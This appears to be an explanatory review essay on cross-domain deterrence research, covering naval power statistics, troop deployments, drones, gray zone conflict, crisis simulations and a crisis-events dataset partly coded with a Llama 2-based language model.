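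No one can know what Sparta would have done in 440 BC if Athens had been weak at sea. Comparing the same rivals at different times helps a little. The imbalance between the two cities was much the same during the peace as when war broke out, so it can't by itself explain both. Something else had changed, perhaps the political stakes or the leaders' hopes of an easy win. Gartland and Osborne (2025), in the *Introduction* to their book on the war, insist that wars are political, social and cultural events, not just military ones. A historian who agreed would probably spend more time on the quarrels among the two cities' allies than on ships.

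An experiment can vary the weapon while keeping the damage the same, which almost never happens in historical cases. Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, described a survey that gave Americans nine versions of an attack on a power plant. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and it caused economic harm, deaths or nuclear fallout. According to Sweijs and Zilincik, this line of research indicates that different weapons have different psychological effects regardless of the physical damage. That supports the volume's general proposition more directly than any of the four historical cases, though people answering a survey may not react as a president would in a crisis.

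### Satellites, networks and trade

The newer domains have less history to study. Schneider's chapter on cyberspace is mainly about uncertainty. She wrote that computer networks can strengthen American forces and so help deter an attack, but that dependence on these networks also gives an opponent a reason to strike them first. She distinguished deterring cyber attacks from using cyber operations to deter something else, and was doubtful about the second because she had found no evidence from wargames that cyber operations are effective signals.

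Benjamin Bahney, Jonathan Pearl and Michael Markey argued in *Antisatellite Weapons and the Growing Instability of Deterrence* that weapons against satellites are making deterrence less stable. Part of the problem, according to Sweijs and Zilincik's reading of the chapter, is that a threat to retaliate on Earth may look disproportionate, because it would probably mean killing people in response to the loss of a machine.

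Two chapters suggest that military threats may not be the main thing to explain. Chin-Hao Huang and David Kang pointed out that East Asian military spending had, by many measures, fallen significantly over 25 years, even though most observers thought China's rise was making the region more tense. They concluded that any account of the region must include trade and social ties, and that a policy which overlooks them risks failure. The choice of measure matters a good deal here, because spending can fall as a share of a fast-growing economy while a country buys more ships every year. The trend has also changed since they wrote. In December 2022, Japan announced that it would raise security spending to 2% of national income by 2027, roughly double its traditional level.

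Joshua Shifrinson studied American efforts to discourage Soviet repression in Poland and East Germany at the end of the Cold War. The United States relied on reassurance and the threat of diplomatic isolation. Shifrinson argued that a change in a government's goals can matter as much as a change in its means. But Mikhail Gorbachev had strong reasons of his own to avoid a crackdown, including the reforms he was attempting at home, so the American contribution is uncertain.

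### Whether the idea is new

The objection that cross-domain deterrence is nothing new came up at the project's 2014 workshop, and Gartzke himself used Athens and Sparta as his introductory example in Prospect Journal's *Interview with Professor Erik Gartzke*. In their concluding chapter, Lindsay and Gartzke answered that the practice was old but that nobody had properly worked out the logic of choosing among different means. They suggested that classical deterrence theory might even be a "subset" of cross-domain deterrence, because it had concentrated on the ends of bargaining and neglected the means.

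Gartzke and Lindsay were more modest in a 2016 draft, which called for "the refinement of deterrence as both a military and political process". They left that passage out of the published volume. Sweijs and Zilincik quoted it in their survey, where they placed Gartzke and Lindsay among the writers who think the old theory needs to be applied better, rather than those who want to rebuild it.

The "subset" claim is nearly true by definition, because a theory that covers every combination of means includes the case in which both sides use nuclear weapons. The theory is interesting only if it can predict what changes when the means change, and the historical chapters offer promising ideas about this more than tested rules.

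The editors reported that their contributors generally found the concept useful, but Patrick Morgan dissented. In his chapter, he warned that writers had stretched deterrence, including the cross-domain kind, to cover far more than it reasonably can. The volume gives him some support, since Greenhill's chapter on migrants and Shifrinson's on diplomacy are about influence but have little to do with preventing a military attack.

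James Morrow, a game theorist, gave the most useful answer to the charge that cross-domain deterrence is nothing new. He argued that for deterrence to work, both sides need to know which acts will bring a response, what the likely response is, and how willing the other side is to carry it out. Schelling had noticed that rivals tend to answer an attack in kind, which makes their responses easier to guess. States lose that guide when the response to a computer intrusion might be a trade sanction or an air strike, and forming expectations is harder still when states hide both their weapons and their identities. Morrow suggested the law of war as a better model than nuclear deterrence, since it establishes in advance what counts as a violation and what states may do about it, but he was pessimistic that any such system could manage so many combinations of attack and response.

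If Morrow is right, the novelty could wear off. Nuclear weapons were once new too, and the United States and the Soviet Union needed years and several crises to learn what to expect from each other.

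## What the statistics and crisis simulations found

Gartzke, Lindsay and their colleagues also tested the project's ideas against records covering many countries and years. Unlike single cases, such records can show how often a type of weapon coincides with peace or conflict. Their study of navies shows both the promise and the main difficulty of this approach.

### Navies: more influence and more disputes

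Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) argued in *The Influence of Seapower on Politics* that a large navy should bring a country more influence and also more conflict. They based this on a comparison between guns on land and guns at sea. In 1944, German forces installed a gun turret from the battleship *Gneisenau* on the Norwegian coast near Trondheim. Anyone within range knew what the guns could do and that they would stay there. On a ship, the same guns can threaten almost any coast in the world, but people on any one coast have to guess whether the ship will come and how long it will stay.

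They used data on the world's navies from 1865 to 2011 and a standard list of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. In most of the tests, each observation covered one country's behavior toward another in a single year, so Britain's behavior toward Germany in 1911 counted separately from Germany's toward Britain. They mainly compared countries with similar military power or spending but different shares of the world's warship tonnage.

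Countries with larger shares had disputes farther from their capitals. They also had more disputes, and the risk climbed more and more steeply as the share grew. But more foreign governments sent them diplomats, which Gartzke and Lindsay treated as a sign of influence.

The finding on disputes matters for "offshore balancing", a proposed American strategy of bringing troops home from foreign bases and relying more on ships and aircraft. Its supporters expect a strong navy to deter attacks. Gartzke and Lindsay concluded that the strategy would keep any fighting farther from home but probably make disputes more common.

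The type of ship also mattered. Battleships were associated with disputes closer to home, perhaps because admirals were afraid of losing them, and they brought less diplomatic recognition than the same tonnage of other ships. Submarines were associated with more disputes, especially diesel attack submarines, which depend on hiding. Missile submarines didn't show this pattern, as the theory predicts for a weapon that deters just by existing. Aircraft carriers were associated with a slightly lower risk of disputes than other warships, and Gartzke and Lindsay suggested that a carrier can make its presence felt from a safe distance without firing.

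Some of these results are fragile. In the first version of the analysis, carriers seemed to reduce diplomatic recognition. Carriers appeared to increase recognition only after Gartzke and Lindsay allowed the effect to vary with the number of carriers.

The evidence on coastlines is weaker still. Gartzke and Lindsay expected a navy's influence to rise with the length of the other country's coast and then fall, because a landlocked country has no ports to blockade and a very long coast is hard to close. They found that countries with longer coasts were more likely to recognize other states, and that the effect flattened out for the longest coasts. But they reported only in a footnote that they found no significant evidence that coastline changed the effect of the other side's navy. The link between coastline and recognition may just mean that coastal countries have more diplomatic ties, perhaps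 because they trade more.

A larger problem is that countries build fleets when they expect trouble overseas, and the trouble may then come whether or not the fleets make it worse. Gartzke and Lindsay replied that this doesn't explain why other countries would be more willing to fight a naval power. But rivals often prepare for the same quarrel, as Britain and Germany did before 1914, when both built battleships largely because of each other.

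In their *Appendix to The Influence of Seapower on Politics*, Gartzke and Lindsay repeated the analysis of distance with separate allowances for pairs that included the United States, for nuclear powers, and for disputes before the Second World War and after the Cold War. The results were much the same, so it is unlikely that one country or period produced the pattern. These checks can't establish whether the fleet or the quarrel came first.

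### Troops, drones and satellites

If ships are a weak sign of commitment because they can leave, soldiers based in an ally's territory should be a stronger one. Both are used for extended deterrence, which means deterring an attack on an ally rather than on oneself. Gartzke and Koji Kagotani studied American deployments abroad in several manuscripts that cPASS lists, including *Trust in Tripwires* (2018). They found that the share of available US forces in a country mattered more than the number of troops.

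The reasoning is that a government gives up more when it sends a larger share of its available soldiers. Sending ten thousand is a small gesture for a government with half a million available, but a serious commitment for one with only twenty thousand left. However, a government can also withdraw its soldiers. In 2004 the Pentagon moved a brigade from South Korea to Iraq, where it needed the troops more.

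The United States doesn't station troops at random, and its choices could bias the comparison either way. It sends troops to allies in danger, so the troops look ineffective if a crisis follows. It also keeps troops in countries that nobody is likely to attack, where they look effective when nothing happens.

Drones are at the other extreme, because they let a government fight without risking its own people. In *The Drawbacks of Drones* (2022), Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh examined the American drone campaign against militants in Pakistan. In theory, fighting without risk hides resolve, so militants may doubt that Washington cares very much and keep fighting. The article links drone strikes to escalation and instability.

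It's hard to know how much of the violence the strikes caused. The United States aimed them at places where militants were already active, and the Pakistani army was fighting its own campaigns in some of the same areas. The militants' reaction is also a poor guide to what a state would do, since a state has cities and an army to lose.

In *Spying from Space* (2021), Bryan Early and Gartzke associated reconnaissance satellites, which make surprise attacks harder to prepare, with fewer serious disputes between states. The main difficulty is that few countries have operated their own spy satellites, and most of those also had nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, either of which could discourage an attack on its own.

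Researchers can't assign weapons to countries at random, so they have to adjust for every other reason that a heavily armed country might get into fights. Some of those reasons, such as a leader's private fears, don't appear in any dataset, which makes these studies much less convincing than a randomized experiment would be.

### Whether limited conflict means that deterrence failed

Gray zone conflict is deliberately limited hostile action that stays below open war, such as sabotage, hacking or sending soldiers without insignia. Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *The Shadow of Deterrence*, pointed out that it could be a success of deterrence as well as a failure, because the attacker may be holding back for fear of a larger war. Officials often treat it as a failure, since somebody is attacking and getting away with it.

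Their formal model separates these two explanations. In one, limited conflict is efficient because the attacker gets most of what it wants with little effort, and it wouldn't do more even if nobody threatened it. In the other, the attacker would like to do more, but a threat stops it.

Suppose a country could gain 8 by invading its neighbor, 5 by sending unmarked soldiers and 2 by hacking, after subtracting its own losses and expenses. It would prefer to invade, but if a powerful ally would defend the neighbor against an invasion, the country sends unmarked soldiers instead. The ally has deterred the invasion. Now suppose invasion would bring only 4 because the country's losses and expenses would be higher. The country then sends unmarked soldiers whether or not the ally would respond to an invasion. An observer sees the same soldiers in both cases, although deterrence explains their use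 only in the first.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to compare places where the threat of war is stronger and weaker. Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues explained this test in *Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict*, a short article written with the same team. Deterrence has had some success if an attacker restrains itself more when the defender is readier to fight, and has probably failed if the attacker's behavior doesn't change.

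Delafield and colleagues found that Russian behavior in Europe was consistent with Russia being deterred. Several well-known cases fit. Estonia was a NATO member when it suffered cyberattacks in 2007. Its officials blamed Russia, but no Russian troops crossed the border. Georgia and Ukraine lacked NATO's protection, and Russia sent tanks into Georgia in 2008 and unmarked soldiers into Crimea in 2014.

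NATO didn't choose its members at random. Moscow may have cared more about Ukraine and Georgia than about Estonia, and NATO may have hesitated to admit them for that reason. If so, Russia might have used more force in those two countries even if NATO had never existed. With only a few interventions by one state to study, it is hard to separate the effect of NATO's threat from the effect of Russia's interests.

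The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a further test. In a Lawfare essay published about five weeks earlier, as Russian troops gathered near the border, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues described the escalation as a symptom of Russia's relative weakness. They argued that Russia's limited methods were often ineffective and that the buildup showed what those methods couldn't achieve.

The deterrence explanation fits the invasion when one compares countries. Russia invaded Ukraine, which the United States had publicly declined to defend with its own troops, and didn't invade the Baltic states. The explanation fits less well over time. Ukraine had no NATO guarantee in 2014 or in 2022, so a change in that guarantee can't explain why Russia kept the war limited for eight years and then escalated. Russia may have expected limited war to be enough and changed its mind when it wasn't, which seems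 to fit the efficiency explanation much better. The model allows both explanations to be partly right, but this makes it harder for any one case to count against the model.

In another account, Echevarria (2025), a strategist at the US Army War College, argued that NATO had designed its measures for attacks like those of 2014, not for a full-scale war by a nuclear power that cared more about Ukraine than NATO did. He also argued that Russia's own deterrence worked, since it kept Washington and Brussels from intervening. The gray zone studies focus less on this effect than on whether the defender restrained the attacker.

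Even successful deterrence of this kind can be unpleasant to live with. *Hesitation Risks Escalation*, from CEPA, a think tank that studies European security, describes cyberattacks, damage to undersea infrastructure, drone incursions and violence by proxies as parts of a single Russian strategy against European allies. Under the deterrence explanation, Russia may use these methods because the threat of war has deterred it from using worse ones. But Braw observed in *Countering Aggression in the Gray Zone* that the absence of an attack may only mean that nobody was planning one.

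### Simulated crises

In *Extended Deterrence Dilemmas in the Grey Zone* (2019), Egle Murauskaite, Gartzke and colleagues used simulated crises to study gray zone threats to the Baltic states. The concern was that Russia might pressure Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania through actions each too small to justify a war. In an earlier manuscript, Gartzke and Murauskaite called this the problem of "boiling frogs", after the story of a frog that stays in the pot because the water warms slowly. NATO could lose a good deal this way without fighting ever seeming worthwhile.

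In a simulation, as in a survey experiment, researchers can change the kind of attack and keep everything else the same. They can also watch people decide to do nothing, a choice that leaves little evidence in real life. Lawrence Livermore also ran a tabletop exercise for the project, in which specialists talked through an invented crisis. Such exercises are good for discovering options that nobody had considered, but they are too few and too informal to show how often leaders would choose those options.

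The players' choices are an uncertain guide to what real leaders would do, because the players don't bear the costs of war. Nobody dies if a player sends troops to Estonia, and no voters punish a player who abandons it. This could make players too bold or too willing to compromise. Differences between versions of the same game are more reliable than the choices themselves, since the stakes are equally unreal in every version. Even then, a leader who was really afraid might not react as the players did to what changed between versions.

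### A record of crises, sentence by sentence

Most conflict datasets record each confrontation as a single entry. The standard list of militarized disputes, for example, reduces the Cuban Missile Crisis to a blockade, a show of force and a stalemate. Such an entry can't show which move led to which. In *Introducing the ICBe Dataset*, Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2022) presented a more detailed record called International Crisis Behavior Events (ICBe). Gartzke and Lindsay were among the contributors.

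The team started with narratives of 471 crises between 1918 and 2017, which researchers on an older project had written to a common plan. Coders read each narrative and recorded up to three events per sentence. For each event, they noted who was involved, whether it was a thought, a statement or an action, whether it was hostile or cooperative, and which domains the forces operated in. The dataset contains 18,783 events.

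Two trained experts and two novices usually coded each crisis, and another expert settled serious disagreements. Experts chose the same label about 65% of the time and novices 31%. The team therefore kept a label only if at least one expert had chosen it and a majority of either the experts or the novices agreed, which raised agreement to 73%. Some of the remaining disagreement was harmless. For example, a threat to attack unless a demand is met can also be a promise not to attack if it is met.

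The team also compared the dataset with other accounts. It gathered 2,020 documents on the Cuban Missile Crisis and listed the 51 details that at least five of them mentioned. The dataset captured nearly everything in the narrative that the coders had used, but that narrative contained only 17 of the 51 details, so even careful coding would have missed the rest. For the 2014 crisis in Ukraine, the narrative contained 23 of 30 details. Some of the missing details were background, such as Cuba's nationalization of businesses.

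Human coding is slow, so Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2024), in *ICBeLLM*, instead used a language model based on Meta's Llama 2, running on two high-end consumer graphics cards. The model split each sentence into separate events and answered mostly multiple-choice questions about them. It then checked many of its own answers and rejected 13% of the ones it checked.

Overall, the model found about 72% of the facts on which the human coders had agreed. It did best on domains and deaths, at 87%, but found only 59% of the types of action and 27% of the details on the size of forces. In the Cuban case, it mixed up which side was offering what in the proposed trade of missiles for an American promise not to invade, and it omitted the promise. Language models have improved greatly since Llama 2, so a newer model would probably make far fewer mistakes.

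### What shortens a crisis

Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *What is Escalation?*, used the language model as an extra coder. The team kept a detail if two experts had reported it, or if one expert and the model had, so the model couldn't add anything alone. Using the model this way raised the number of entries from 9,358 to 15,487. The paper became a chapter in a 2026 book on a century of international crises.

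The chapter defines an action as escalatory if it makes a crisis longer. The team measured length in steps, each a sentence describing at least one event. The 475 crises had 7,126 steps, with a median of 13 per crisis. At every step, a statistical model predicted how many were left, based on how recently each of 140 behaviors and details had appeared. The team tested these predictions only on crises it had kept out of the model's training. For the Cuban Missile Crisis, the model initially predicted about ten more steps. Its estimate rose when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, then fell to four after a formal agreement and a withdrawal.

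The results gave little support to the classic views that firmness makes an opponent back down or provokes a spiral of retaliation. Mobilizations, weapons tests and ultimatums usually meant that the crisis would continue. Surrenders, retreats, large gains of territory and, to a lesser degree, battles usually came near the end. New military alliances were the strongest sign of a longer crisis.

Douglass and colleagues thought this fitted the bargaining model best. A battle helps both sides see who is likely to win, while a new alliance makes the outcome harder to guess. They stressed that they had found correlations, not causes. For instance, mediation often came shortly before the end. But mediators may succeed mainly when both sides are already tired of fighting, or the historians may have described mediation last in their accounts.

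The definition of escalation is also a problem. If the narrative describes a country's conquest of its neighbor in only two sentences, the crisis is short, so the conquest would count as calming. One of the clearest signs that a crisis was nearly over was a statement in the narrative that somebody thought it was over, which would give a president little guidance. The chapter also doesn't show whether responding in a different domain makes escalation more or less likely, although the dataset records the domains needed to study this.

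The chapter found little sign that countries in a crisis backed down because an opponent had escalated. More often, they matched each other's moves. This is evidence against relying on threats once a crisis has begun, but it is weaker evidence about threats that work earlier, because a government that was too afraid of the response to move its troops probably never started a crisis for historians to record.
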